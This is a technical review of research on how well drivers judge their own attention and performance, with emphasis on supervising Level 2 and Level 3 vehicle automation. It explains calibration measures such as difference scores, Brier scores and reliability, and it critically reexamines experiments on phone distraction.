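# How accurately people judge their own attention, and what this means for supervising automation

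## Attention, distraction and the job of supervising automation

In research on attention, calibration means how closely a person's judgement of their own attention or performance matches a measurement of it. A driver is poorly calibrated if they believe they watched the road for a whole trip but a camera shows they looked at a phone for a tenth of it. These judgements are part of metacognition, a person's monitoring of their own mental processes, and can be too high or too low. Unverricht (2019), in *Effects of Focal on Driver Calibration of Attention Maintenance Performance*, gives an example of each: one driver overestimates their awareness of the surroundings and starts texting, while another underestimates their ability to merge onto a busy highway, slows down, and then has to merge abruptly.

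Automation makes it more important that people judge their own attention accurately. A driver who steers by hand has to pay some attention to stay in the lane, but a driver watching a car steer itself can stop paying attention for minutes and see no difference in how the car behaves. Their decision to look back at the road therefore depends largely on whether they feel attentive enough. Most of the direct evidence on how accurate that feeling is comes from driving. When researchers study people who check a computer's advice, they usually record what those people accepted or missed, and seldom ask how attentive they thought they were.

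### What a supervisor has to do

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time. According to *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International's one-page chart of the standard, the person in the driver's seat is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals", and "must constantly supervise". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". This is hard because the driver cannot count on an alarm and has to notice the problem unaided. The driver also chooses when to switch the system on and off, according to *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's reprint of the standard's table of roles.

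At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person may look away but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, the car keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. If the person does not respond, the car may stop in its lane, which ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) includes among its fallback measures. A Level 2 driver therefore needs to know whether they are watching closely enough now, while a Level 3 user needs to know whether they could switch from whatever they are doing to driving competently within a few seconds.

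The levels of driving automation assign duties rather than describe behaviour. ISO and SAE International define a driver's role by what the system's design expects of them, so a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". The standard does not address whether people actually supervise, which is a question for psychologists.

In practice, most people who supervise a car's automation will be using a Level 2 system. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), manufacturers are liable when a Level 3 system is driving, and the German Level 3 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 but work only on approved motorways in good weather, until recently at no more than 60 km/h. BMW is dropping its system from this year's 7 Series. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that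 Mercedes left its own out of the refreshed S-Class. Meanwhile, Level 2 systems are doing more. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes one Mercedes system that drives from start to destination through city streets as long as the driver supervises, and another that changes lanes and takes off-ramps at up to 85 mph. Each such improvement gives the driver less to do but doesn't reduce the duty to watch. The UN rules for these systems also require cars to monitor the driver, usually with sensors and software that estimate attention from the eyes, head or hands.

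Advisory systems fall outside the six levels because they inform or warn and leave the task to the person. An example is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan. Supervising it means checking its marks and looking for anything it missed. The person reading the scan gets nothing like a takeover request to flag a worrying image, and a missed tumour may not come to light for months. People can fail by monitoring too loosely (automation complacency) or by following the advice without enough checking (automation bias). They have to judge for themselves whether they have looked hard enough to disagree with the software.

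### Kinds of inattention

Lee, Regan and Young (2008), in *What Drives Distraction?*, define driver distraction as a diversion of attention from activities critical for safe driving towards a competing activity. The competing activity can be using a touchscreen, talking to a passenger, eating or thinking about something else. Researchers often classify distraction by whether it takes the driver's eyes off the road, hands off the wheel or mind off driving.

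Visual distraction is the easiest to record, since a camera can follow the eyes. Cognitive distraction is harder to record because the driver may still be watching the road. A driver on a hands-free call looks ahead and holds the wheel, but Lee and colleagues estimate that the distraction delays the driver's reaction to a braking car ahead by roughly 300 milliseconds. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* notes that drivers can look straight at something and fail to see it. A measure based on gaze alone would therefore count some distracted drivers as attentive.

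Mind-wandering is a shift of attention from the task to thoughts that the person generates. Terminology varies, and *Detection-Response Task* uses "endogenous distraction", meaning distraction from within, for both being lost in thought and working on an unrelated problem. It is useful in practice to distinguish mind-wandering from a phone call, because a driver hears the phone ring and can decide not to answer. Nobody decides to start a daydream at a particular junction, so there is no obvious moment to ask whether it is safe.

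Sleepiness can reduce a driver's attention to the road without any competing activity, even when the driver is trying hard to watch it. It is also harder to judge in oneself than distraction by a phone, because the driver has to make the judgement while falling asleep.

Situation awareness is distinct from attention. It means perceiving what is happening nearby, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A Level 3 user who looks up from a film at a takeover request may be fully attentive within a second and see brake lights, but not yet know that the lane ahead is closed or that the van alongside is about to move across. Because situation awareness takes longer to rebuild than attention, people can judge correctly that they are alert while wrongly believing that they know what is going on. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025),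 a review of 34 studies, sorts 23 influences on situation awareness into four groups: the system and its task, the traffic situation, the individual driver, and whatever the driver was doing instead of driving.

### Judging before, during and after

People judge their own attention at three different times, and accuracy at one time does not guarantee accuracy at another.

Before doing something like reading a message, drivers seem to forecast whether they will still be safe if they do it. *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios* describes an experiment that blocked drivers' view of a simulated road for periods of different lengths. Drivers had fewer of these blackouts when the road was demanding and the blackout was long, and they gathered information about the road before giving up their view of it. This shows that drivers planned ahead, but not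 whether their plans were any good.

Drivers judge their attention during the act when they sense, halfway through a message, that they have looked down for too long. Researchers have trouble measuring this, because asking a driver "are you attending?" tends to make them attend. Ratings given afterwards are much easier to collect. Unverricht had 36 young drivers complete four simulated drives. After each drive, they marked a 10-centimetre line to show how well they had kept their glances inside the car under two seconds, and another to show how confident they were in that rating. Ratings like these come too late to prevent the glances they describe and can only improve later ones.

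Drivers also hold general opinions of their skill, such as "I'm a good driver", that don't refer to any particular moment. Horrey, Lesch and Liang (2016), in *Drivers' calibration in self-evaluated performance*, distinguish these opinions from drivers' estimates of their own performance and of current task demands. They warn that errors in the estimates may stop drivers from adjusting their behaviour when they should.

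### Demand against capability

A correct forecast would have to account for both task demand and the driver's capability, the two parts of the psychologist Ray Fuller's task-capability interface model. Task demand depends on the road, the weather, other traffic and the driver's own speed. Capability is what training and experience have given the driver, less whatever fatigue, distraction or mood takes away at the moment. The driver has control while capability exceeds demand. When demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control and either collides or has what Fuller calls a lucky escape, in which somebody else brakes or swerves in time.

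Fuller argues that drivers try to keep the difficulty of the task, the margin between demand and capability, at a level they are comfortable with. They do this by slowing down, hanging back or putting off a phone call. But they can only act on demand and capability as they perceive them, so a driver who overestimates their capability will think the margin is larger than it is. Critics often complain that the model describes driving without predicting much.

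A driver travelling at 110 km/h, about 30.6 metres per second, covers about 61 metres during a two-second glance at the navigation screen. Suppose the car in front is also 61 metres ahead, both cars can brake equally hard, and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react (an assumed but ordinary figure). If the car in front brakes hard while the driver is watching the road, the driver's car travels 46 metres before braking, and the cars stop about 15 metres apart. If the car in front brakes just as the driver looks down, the delay grows to 3.5 seconds. The driver's car then travels 107 metres before braking, which is more than the 61-metre gap, so it hits the car in front.

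With equal braking, then, the driver avoids a collision only if

$$h \ge r + g,$$

where $h$ is the gap to the car in front in seconds, $r$ the reaction time and $g$ the length of the glance. Every extra second of looking away needs an extra second of gap. In this example the longest glance that would be safe in the worst case is half a second.

Drivers seem to make a similar trade. In *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* (Pekkanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2017), 18 people followed a simulated car hidden behind a black rectangle. They could pull a lever to remove the rectangle for 300 milliseconds, and were told to save fuel and use as few glimpses as possible. They left a longer gap than in their ordinary following, and the extra seconds roughly matched how long they typically went without looking. Across participants, the rank correlation between the two was 0.84. Within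 a single drive, participants also went longer without looking when the gap was larger.

It is somewhat encouraging that people manage their glances sensibly when the distance ahead, the cue that matters, is easy to see and the loss of vision is obvious. But the participants never rated their own attention and did not have to steer. A daydreaming driver also has no visible sign, like the experiment's black rectangle, that their attention has lapsed. And because a Level 2 car keeps a set following gap, the driver no longer drops back a little before looking away and has to rely on timing the glance well.

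Unverricht traces the two-second figure to a study that recorded drivers in 100 cars on real roads and found a higher crash risk when they looked away from the road for longer than two seconds. The figure is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee safety. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* questions any general limit, because the time a driver can safely look away varies between people and situations. By the arithmetic above, looking away for two seconds is harmless on an empty road but far too long with a two-second gap to the car ahead.

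### The loop, and where it goes wrong

Fuller's comparison covers a single moment. In *Calibration of skill and judgment in driving* (2015), Horrey, Lesch and colleagues place that moment in a loop, in which each judgement shapes an action and the apparent result shapes the next judgement. They combined models of how drivers regulate demand with a model of human information processing and the lens model, which describes how people infer something they cannot see from cues they can. Drivers have to infer both demand and their own attention because they cannot see either directly. For the glance at the navigation screen, the loop runs roughly like this.

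1. The driver picks up cues: the gap ahead, the speed, how busy the road looks, how alert they feel. Errors start here if they neglect available information, such as a sign for a lane closure.
2. They combine the cues into an estimate of demand and an estimate of how well they are doing. Horrey, Lesch and colleagues blame errors on incomplete processing and on giving cues the wrong weight, as well as on neglect. A Level 2 driver who takes the car's smooth path down the lane as a sign of their own good driving is weighting a cue that says almost nothing about them.
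3. They compare the two estimates and choose to look now, wait or slow down. Some bad choices at this step are not calibration errors at all. A driver may know perfectly well that the glance is risky and take it because they are about to miss the exit.
4. They look, and see only part of what follows. Whatever happened on the road in those two seconds, they did not see it.
5. They update. Nothing bad happened, so the glance was apparently fine, and the next one feels safer.

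The last two steps do the most lasting damage, and Lee and colleagues explain why. Peripheral vision is good enough to keep a car in its lane, so a driver who looks away finds the car still in the lane and concludes that all is well. Detecting a hard-braking car needs direct vision, but hard braking is rare, so drivers seldom find out that they would have missed it. Fuller's lucky escape makes this worse, because when another driver brakes to make room, the distracted driver may never notice and so remembers the near miss as a success. Lee and colleagues add that even a crash seldom changes a driver's behaviour for long.

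Errors can also build up within a single pass through the loop. Lee and colleagues tell the story of Sam, who starts looking for a playlist while driving out of a city. A car merges in front, and Sam eases off to widen the gap, which is good regulation. He then scrolls past the right playlist and keeps looking to find it again. The car in front brakes, and Sam looks up as he is crashing into it. His decision to look for the playlist may have been reasonable for the task he expected, but the search took longer, the gap had already shrunk, and he never made a second forecast.

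When Sam steers by hand, a long look at the playlist tends to end with the car wobbling or drifting towards the line, which is a crude signal that the look was too long. Lane centring, which is part of every Level 2 system, removes that signal.

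## How the accuracy of self-assessed attention is measured

To find out how well drivers judge their own attention, researchers need something to compare the judgements with. They cannot measure attention directly, so they record things that attention ought to affect, all of which also depend on other factors.

### What researchers compare ratings with

Researchers often measure glance length because an eye tracker can record it without the driver's help. Unverricht timed each look from the video frame in which the driver's eyes left the road to the frame in which they returned, and divided the number of looks longer than two seconds by the total number of looks. This ratio can fall even when the driver spends more time looking away from the road. For example, a driver who has 15 seconds to find a place on a navigation app might take two three-second looks and two one-second looks. Half the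 looks are longer than two seconds, and the driver's eyes are off the road for 8 seconds. If the driver adds four one-second looks, the share of long looks falls to a quarter, but their eyes are off the road for 12 of the 15 seconds.

Glance length also does not identify drivers who look at the road without processing what they see. Unverricht suggests adding hazards to the simulated drive to test whether drivers anticipate them.

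Reaction time is closer to what matters for safety. In *Awareness of Performance Decrements Due to Distraction in Younger and Older Drivers*, Horrey, Lesch and Garabet had 40 people drive a minivan around a half-mile test track while doing mental arithmetic over a phone. On some laps a traffic light changed and the driver had to stop as quickly as possible. Braking time depends on attention, but also on how fast drivers move their foot and whether they expect to have to stop. It also measures attention only when the light changes, so a driver who daydreams for most of a lap and refocuses just in time looks fully attentive.

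The same experiment counted a stop as an error if the driver failed to stop or overshot the line. Drivers also had to pass large dials beside the track, called pace clocks, while the moving hand was in the green half. Even with no phone task, drivers made errors on 26% of the stops. Some of those errors may have come from lapses of attention, but a driver can watch the light closely and still misjudge the braking distance. A driver can also stop attending for several seconds on an empty stretch without making an error.

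With thought probes, a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment and the driver reports whether their mind was on the driving. This catches daydreams that a camera would miss, but the answer is another self-report. If a driver's probe answers match a rating they give afterwards, that shows only that the two reports agree. In *Mind-Wandering and Driving*, Walker and Trick tested the method itself by comparing mind-wandering and driving performance when they probed people during the drive and when they asked them afterwards.

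Even a trained examiner's verdict on a 30-minute drive may be an unreliable standard for judging what drivers say about themselves. De Winter and Kovácsová (2016), in *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement*, describe a study in which people took a driving test twice, with a different examiner each time, and the two results agreed surprisingly poorly.

Whether drivers are found to be "well calibrated" depends on which measure is used. A driver may know that they looked at the screen for too long but not that they brake late when they are on the phone.

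### Bias and relative accuracy

Suppose four drivers each estimate what percentage of their glances lasted two seconds or less. The table gives the measured percentages and two invented sets of estimates.

| Driver | Measured | Estimates, set A | Estimates, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 50 |

Bias is the average of each driver's estimate minus the measurement. It is 20 points in set A, where every driver overestimates by 20 points, and zero in set B, where the overestimates and underestimates cancel.

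Researchers usually measure relative accuracy with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Set A has a correlation of 1 because the drivers who think they did worse did do worse. Set B has a correlation of −1 because the worst driver gives the highest estimate and the best driver gives the lowest. A researcher who looked only at bias would call the drivers in set B accurate, and one who looked only at the correlation would call the drivers in set A accurate.

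The two kinds of error need different remedies. Telling the drivers in set A to subtract 20 points from their estimates would correct the estimates completely. That advice wouldn't help the drivers in set B, who need better information about their own glances.

A correlation across drivers shows whether less attentive people know that they are less attentive than others. A driver might know this and still not notice when they are distracted, which is what someone supervising a Level 2 car needs to do. To measure that ability, researchers have to collect many ratings from each person and correlate them with that person's measured attention at the same moments.

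### Why "better than average" is a poor measure

Svenson (1981) asked people to rate their driving skill and safety against those of the other participants, and most placed themselves well above the middle. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, a preregistered study with 1,203 participants, replicated the result. No more than half of a group can be above its median, so the ratings alone show that some of these people were wrong.

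Asking drivers whether they are better than the median can show that a group overestimates itself, but it is nearly useless for judging any one driver's calibration. If 80 people in 100 say they are above the median, at least 30 of them are mistaken, but a researcher can't tell which ones from the answers alone. Without a measurement of each person's driving to compare with the rating, the researcher also can't calculate relative accuracy.

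The wording of the question also matters. Many surveys ask about the "average" driver, and most people can be better than average if a few are very bad. If nine drivers have no crashes and the tenth has ten, the average is one crash and nine of the ten do better. This objection does not apply to Svenson's result, which concerns the median. Unverricht reviews two other objections to the wording. People may hear "average" as an insult and avoid it, and when the question leaves "good driving" undefined, they can choose whichever aspects favour them. A cautious driver and a quick, smooth one can then both sincerely claim to be better than the other.

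Self-ratings also depend on whom people are asked to compare themselves with. In *Comparative perceptions of driver ability*, up to 80% of drivers rated themselves above average on important characteristics, but the same drivers rated themselves below "a very good driver". Rating oneself between average and very good is not obviously arrogant.

*Multiple Facets Of Overconfidence* (2016) separates three errors that people tend to treat as one: overestimating one's own performance, overplacing oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's judgement is exact (overprecision). Men and women differed in overplacement but not in overprecision, so whether men are more overconfident drivers depends on which error the researcher measures. Overplacement can also come from a low opinion of other drivers rather than a high opinion of oneself.

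Even a correct answer to the question would be weak evidence of how well a driver pays attention, because a driver who is better than 90% of others can still spend four seconds looking for a playlist.

A better approach is to ask people about a specific drive and have someone else rate the same drive on the same scale. Nakai (2011) did this in *A Study on the Accuracy of Self-Assessed Driving Skill* with 2,021 Japanese driving-test candidates. Shortly after passing, they rated themselves on 19 items, from using indicators to safety checks, and the examiner rated them on the same items. Each person's self-rating can therefore be compared with the examiner's in points on the same scale. However, the examiner's ratings have the noise that De Winter and Kovácsová describe, and people who have just passed a test have a reason to think well of their driving.

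### The normalised difference score

Often the rating and the measurement have different units. Unverricht's self-ratings were distances along the 10-centimetre line, while the eye tracker produced a proportion of glances. To subtract one from the other, a researcher first has to put both on a common scale:

$$D = S' - O'$$

Here $S'$ is the normalised self-rating and $O'$ is the normalised measurement, and a higher number means better performance on both. A positive $D$ counts as overestimation, a negative $D$ as underestimation, and zero as perfect calibration. Roberts, Horrey and Liang (2016), in *Measurement of driver calibration and the impact of feedback*, compared scores of this kind with the Brier score on a test track.

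What $D$ means depends on how the researcher normalises, and there are three obvious ways to do it.

- **Z-scores.** Subtract the sample's mean from each value and divide by the sample's standard deviation. The ratings and the measurements then both average zero, so $D$ averages zero across the sample whatever the drivers are like.
- **The sample's range.** Give the lowest value in the sample 0, the highest 1, and place everyone else in between.
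- **The scale's fixed ends.** Divide the mark on the line by 10 centimetres and leave the proportion of acceptable glances as it is.

The first two methods compare each driver with the other participants. All four drivers in set A in the table above overestimated by 20 points, yet both methods give every driver a $D$ of exactly zero. With these methods, "overestimation" means that a driver stands higher among the sample's ratings than among its measurements. The third method avoids this problem but treats a mark at 6 centimetres as meaning "60% of my glances were short enough", which the driver may not have meant.

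The scores in Unverricht's study cannot be z-scores pooled over the whole sample. The two groups, one with attention training and one without, had 18 people each, so pooled z-scores would have given them equal and opposite means. Their means were −0.16 and +0.24.

The fixed-ends method doesn't fit well either. In the untrained group, 64% of glances lasted two seconds or less, and drivers' average rating straight after each drive was 6.4 out of 10, which is almost no bias on fixed ends. The published +0.24 comes from a separate rating at the end of the session, which would have had to average about 8.8 out of 10 to produce it. That is a big jump from 6.4, though people can change their minds. The score more likely compares drivers with each other, at least in part, so it is safer to read +0.24 as "overestimated more than the trained group did" than as overestimation in absolute terms.

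Difference scores can also create a misleading correlation with measured performance. Suppose that drivers' ratings are unrelated to their measured performance and that both have the same variance. The correlation between $D$ and measured performance will be about −0.71, because the measurement is subtracted to get $D$. The worst performers will appear to overestimate the most, even if everyone picked their rating at random. Noise in the measurement adds to this effect. A study reporting that poor drivers are the most overconfident needs to show that the pattern is stronger than this arithmetic alone would produce.

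### The Brier score

The difference score doesn't account for how sure drivers are. A driver who rates their attention as high gets the same score whether they say they are guessing or certain. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, includes confidence. It is the average squared difference between the person's confidence in each judgement, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means that the person was always certain and always wrong.

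The score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = c(1-c) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (r_t - c_t)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (c_t - c)^2$$

$N$ is the number of judgements and $c$ is the proportion that were right. The sums run over confidence levels $t$, where $n_t$ is the number of judgements at that level, $r_t$ is the confidence, and $c_t$ is the proportion of those judgements that were right.

- **Knowledge**, $c(1-c)$, depends only on how often the person was right. It is largest, at 0.25, when they are right half the time. It falls to zero if they are always right, but also if they are always wrong, so the name is misleading.
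- **Calibration**, the second term, is the average squared gap between confidence and the proportion right. This is a narrower sense of the word than the general one.
- **Resolution**, the last term, measures how far the proportion right differs between levels of confidence. It lowers the score, because a person whose confident judgements are right more often than their hesitant ones has some insight.

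Suppose a driver makes ten judgements, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and gets three of each five right. The driver is right 60% of the time overall, so knowledge is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Confidence matches accuracy at 0.6 but exceeds it by 0.3 at 0.9. Squaring that gap gives 0.09, and since half the judgements are at that level, calibration is 0.045. Resolution is zero because the driver is right equally often at both confidence levels. The score is 0.24 + 0.045 − 0 = 0.285.

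If the driver instead gets four of the confident judgements right and only two of the hesitant ones, the total is still six out of ten, so knowledge stays at 0.24. Calibration improves to 0.025 and resolution rises to 0.04, for a score of 0.225. The driver's confidence is now a useful guide to which judgements are right.

Most of the score in both cases comes from the knowledge term, so comparing two drivers' total scores mixes up how often they were right with how well they judged whether they were right. Squaring also removes the direction of the error. Overconfidence of 0.2 and underconfidence of 0.2 affect the score equally, so a researcher studying bias needs a separate measure.

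The score is also hard to apply to attention because it requires each judgement to be either right or wrong. A forecast such as "It will rain tomorrow" turns out to be right or wrong, but "I kept my glances fairly short" has no clear point at which it becomes wrong. Unverricht therefore split the responses into two categories at the midpoint. This puts marks at 4.9 and 5.1 centimetres in different categories, and marks at 5.1 and 9.9 centimetres in the same one. Using three or four categories did not change the results.

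The two groups of drivers in that study averaged 0.15 and 0.18. Unverricht takes these scores as a sign of poor calibration because they are significantly above zero, but that test is far too strict, since only a person who is always certain and always right scores zero. Both groups did better than the 0.25 a person would score by answering "0.5" every time.

The calibration term alone averaged 0.08 in both groups, but it was based on only four judgements per driver. Over four judgements, a perfectly calibrated driver who always said 0.75, and was right 75% of the time in the long run, would have an average calibration term of about 0.047 by chance, more than half of what Unverricht found. Roberts and colleagues had 720 judgements to Unverricht's 144. They found that the Brier and difference scores gave broadly similar results, with some differences in detail, whereas in Unverricht's training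 trial the two measures led to different conclusions about whether training had helped.

### How noise hides accuracy

Luck of this kind affects every measure in this section. The standard way to describe it is reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 1 means no noise, and 0 means nothing but noise. Noise in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

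$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.3.

Subtracting one good measurement from another can produce a score with a reliability of only 0.5. Horrey and colleagues tested whether drivers could judge how much the phone task harmed their driving. They compared each driver's rating of their performance while distracted with the same driver's rating without the phone, which removes any general tendency to give high or low ratings. They did the same with measured performance and expressed both changes as percentages.

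For a simple difference between two scores with equal variances, the reliability is

$$\frac{\bar{\rho} - r}{1 - r},$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average reliability of the two scores and $r$ the correlation between them. Say both scores have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, because people who brake quickly without a phone also tend to brake quickly with one. The difference then has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Subtracting cancels much of what the two scores share, which is mostly real, and keeps the noise from both.

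The reliability falls further as drivers become more consistent between the two conditions. If the correlation between conditions were 0.7, the reliability would drop to a third.

The test-track measurements appear to have been quite noisy. Each block had eight laps and the light changed on 37.5% of them, so each driver had three stops per block. With the phone task, drivers got 48% of stops wrong on average. If a driver's long-run error rate were 48%, the rate observed over three stops would typically be off by about 29 percentage points. The phone task raised the average error rate by only 22 points, so a single driver's measured increase could easily be mostly chance.

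Horrey and colleagues found correlations from −0.38 to 0.16 between drivers' estimated and actual losses in performance, and they did not report the reliability of their measures. Correlations this low would be expected if drivers had no insight, but several are also compatible with moderate insight and noisy measures. With 40 drivers, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.3 runs from about −0.01 to 0.56, so a true correlation of 0.6 could easily fail to reach significance if noise reduced it to 0.3. The −0.38 is harder to explain this way, because noise makes a positive relationship look negative only by chance.

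Running more trials per person is a simple but tedious way to improve reliability. Four times as many trials would raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.48.

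## Drivers' estimates of distraction compared with its measured effects

Only a few researchers have compared how much drivers think a distraction impairs their driving with how much it actually does. Most of these comparisons date from 2004 to 2010, and the participants steered by hand, usually around a closed track. The phones are out of date, but the field still relies on the results. In each experiment, drivers estimated their dual-task cost, which is the performance they lose when they add a second task to driving.

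### Confidence before the drive

Lesch and Hancock (2004), in *Driving performance during concurrent cell-phone use*, asked drivers to rate how comfortable they felt dealing with distractions at the wheel, on a four-point scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". The drivers then did a memory task while driving around a test track. On some trials the prompt appeared just as a traffic light changed, and the researchers measured how quickly and accurately the drivers stopped.

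Among the men, the phone task impaired the more confident drivers less. Among the women, confidence did not predict the impairment, and the more confident older women did worse. Drivers who gave the same confidence rating could also have very different delays. Among equally confident drivers, the phone task delayed braking by 0.07 seconds for older men, 0.10 seconds for younger men and women, and 0.38 seconds for older women. At 50 km/h, a car travels about one metre in 0.07 seconds and more than five metres in 0.38 seconds.

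Horrey and colleagues distinguish general opinions, such as this kind of confidence rating, from drivers' estimates of their performance on a particular drive. The test also used a visual prompt, which competed for the driver's eyes at the moment the light changed. Someone who copes well with hands-free calls could reasonably answer "comfortable" and still do badly on this test.

### Forty drivers and a phone

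Horrey and colleagues dropped the visual prompt and asked 40 drivers, half aged 18 to 34 and half aged 55 to 82, to rate their performance after driving. Each driver did one block of laps with a hand-held phone, one with a hands-free phone and one with no phone task. In the phone task, drivers heard a number every seven seconds, added it to the previous one and said the answer aloud, earning five cents for each correct sum. After each block they rated how well they had done on each part of the driving, including stopping at the traffic light and passing dials called pace clocks while the hand was in the green half.

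The phone task made all three measures worse, and the hands-free phone was no better than the hand-held one.

| Measure | No phone task | Hand-held | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace clocks passed correctly | 82.2% | 71.1% | 73.9% |
| Braking response time | 0.88 s | 0.96 s | 0.94 s |
| Stops with an error | 26% | 48% | 48% |

These are the correlations between estimated and measured losses across all the drivers, with 95% confidence intervals.

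| Measure | Hand-held | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Braking response time | 0.06 (−0.28 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.33 to 0.31) |
| Pace clocks | 0.16 (−0.18 to 0.46) | 0.10 (−0.22 to 0.40) |
| Stopping errors | 0.11 (−0.23 to 0.42) | −0.38 (−0.62 to −0.07) |

Five of the six intervals include zero. The sixth, for the hands-free phone, is entirely negative, meaning that drivers who thought they had lost the least tended to have the largest increase in stopping errors. The upper ends of the other five run from 0.31 to 0.46, so the drivers may have had some insight, and measurement noise may have hidden more of it.

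Drivers unsurprisingly misjudged their braking times. The phone task added 0.06 to 0.08 seconds, in which a car at the track's 48 km/h limit travels about a metre, and a driver has no obvious way to notice such a small delay. Drivers were no better at judging their stopping errors, although overshooting a line between two traffic cones is much easier to notice.

General overconfidence does not appear to explain why drivers misjudge how much using a phone affects their driving. Horrey and colleagues found that these errors were unrelated to several measures of how overconfident drivers were about their safety and skill.

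The most striking results came from splitting the sample by age and sex. Among young men using the hands-free phone, estimated and actual increases in stopping errors correlated at −0.91 (interval −0.98 to −0.66). Among older men, the same correlation was 0.71, and for braking time with the hand-held phone it was 0.82. Horrey and colleagues suggested that young men might need targeted help.

These subgroup results are fragile because each group had about ten drivers, there were 24 subgroup correlations, and each driver's error rate came from only three stops per block. A value of −0.91 is still hard to dismiss as luck, but the same young men had a correlation of 0.05 on the same measure with the hand-held phone, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.69. If young men were generally unaware of their own errors, this should have shown up with the hand-held phone too. Lesch and Hancock had recommended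 aiming campaigns about distraction particularly at women. Two similar studies with one researcher in common therefore singled out opposite groups, which is a good reason not to base a campaign on either.

### When the second task is engaging

People might also judge their driving by how the other task is going. In *Dissociation between driving performance and drivers' subjective estimates of performance and workload* (2009), Horrey, Lesch and Garabet had 41 younger and older drivers do simple mental arithmetic and play an engaging object-guessing game while driving on a test track. Drivers tended to rate their driving as better during the game, although it was worse. Crisler (2010), in *Are Distracted Drivers Aware That They Are Distracted?*, adds that this held for braking time, pace clocks and steadiness in the lane.

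Drivers rated the workloads of the tasks differently when they did each one on its own, but rated them the same when they did them while driving. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had not accounted for the extra demand of doing two things at once.

Crisler used the same two tasks in a simulator with 15 students, and the reversal did not recur. The students drove a winding road at a constant 55 mph past 210 pedestrians, a few of whom stepped into the road, and pressed a button when they saw one move. They did this with no second task and while repeating words, doing the arithmetic, playing the guessing game or texting. After each condition, they rated their driving on a line from "extremely dangerous" to "perfectly safe". The ratings for the arithmetic and the game did not differ significantly. Students responded slightly more slowly to the pedestrians during the game, but the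 difference fell just short of significance.

Crisler's explanation is that the game was harder in this version. Pilot results suggested that Horrey's participants had guessed more of the objects. If people judge their driving partly by how well the game goes, they will rate their driving higher when they guess correctly more often. Drivers might then also overrate their driving when a phone conversation is going well. But Crisler did not vary the difficulty of the game, so the explanation is untested.

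### Practice and visible feedback

Drivers might learn how much a distraction affects their driving by experiencing it repeatedly. Researchers tested this by having 12 drivers aged 20 to 24 complete four sessions on a half-mile test track within two weeks. The drivers heard arithmetic problems through speakers, with a new number or operation every 1.5 seconds, and had to keep a running total. In each session they drove without the problems, solved problems while parked, and did both together. After each block they rated their performance on each task by marking a point on a line from "total failure" to "perfect".

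Drivers' estimates did not become significantly more accurate between the first session and the last. They thought that combining the tasks had harmed their arithmetic nearly five times as much as it had, and their speed control (passing the pace clocks on green) more than six times as much. They also overestimated the harm to their lane keeping, though not significantly.

Those multiples are uncertain. The arithmetic did not significantly worsen the driving, so the "six times" comes from dividing by a small, uncertain loss. If the estimated loss is twelve points and the real loss is two, the ratio is six, but if noise moves the measured loss to one point, the ratio doubles. The estimated and measured losses are also on different scales, and a tenth of the line between failure and perfection need not equal a tenth of the pace clocks. The experiment supports the claim that these drivers exaggerated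 how much the arithmetic worsened their driving, but not the exact multiple. It also doesn't show that practice is useless. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a real improvement.

Drivers judged their losses more accurately on some tasks than on others. Those who reported the biggest losses in arithmetic did have the biggest losses, in both the first and last sessions. The same was true of speed control in the last session, but not of lane keeping in either. The researchers' explanation was that mistakes are easier to notice in some tasks. A driver can see whether the clock's hand is in the red or the green half, and knows when they have lost track of a sum. It is much harder to notice the car swaying a few centimetres more than usual.

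This explanation accounts for which drivers were harmed more than others, but not for how much they were harmed, because the drivers exaggerated the harm most on the two tasks with visible feedback. It also only partly fits the other experiments, since Horrey and colleagues used the same kind of pace clocks and found correlations of only 0.16 and 0.10.

Roberts and colleagues provide better support. They had 24 drivers pass pace clocks, stop at a traffic light, drive through traffic cones and hold a steady speed. The drivers were reasonably well calibrated on the first three tasks, where they could see the outcome, but they misjudged how well they had held their speed. A speedometer shows only the current speed, so drivers have to remember how the needle moved to judge a whole block. Feedback from the researchers improved calibration only on the speed task.

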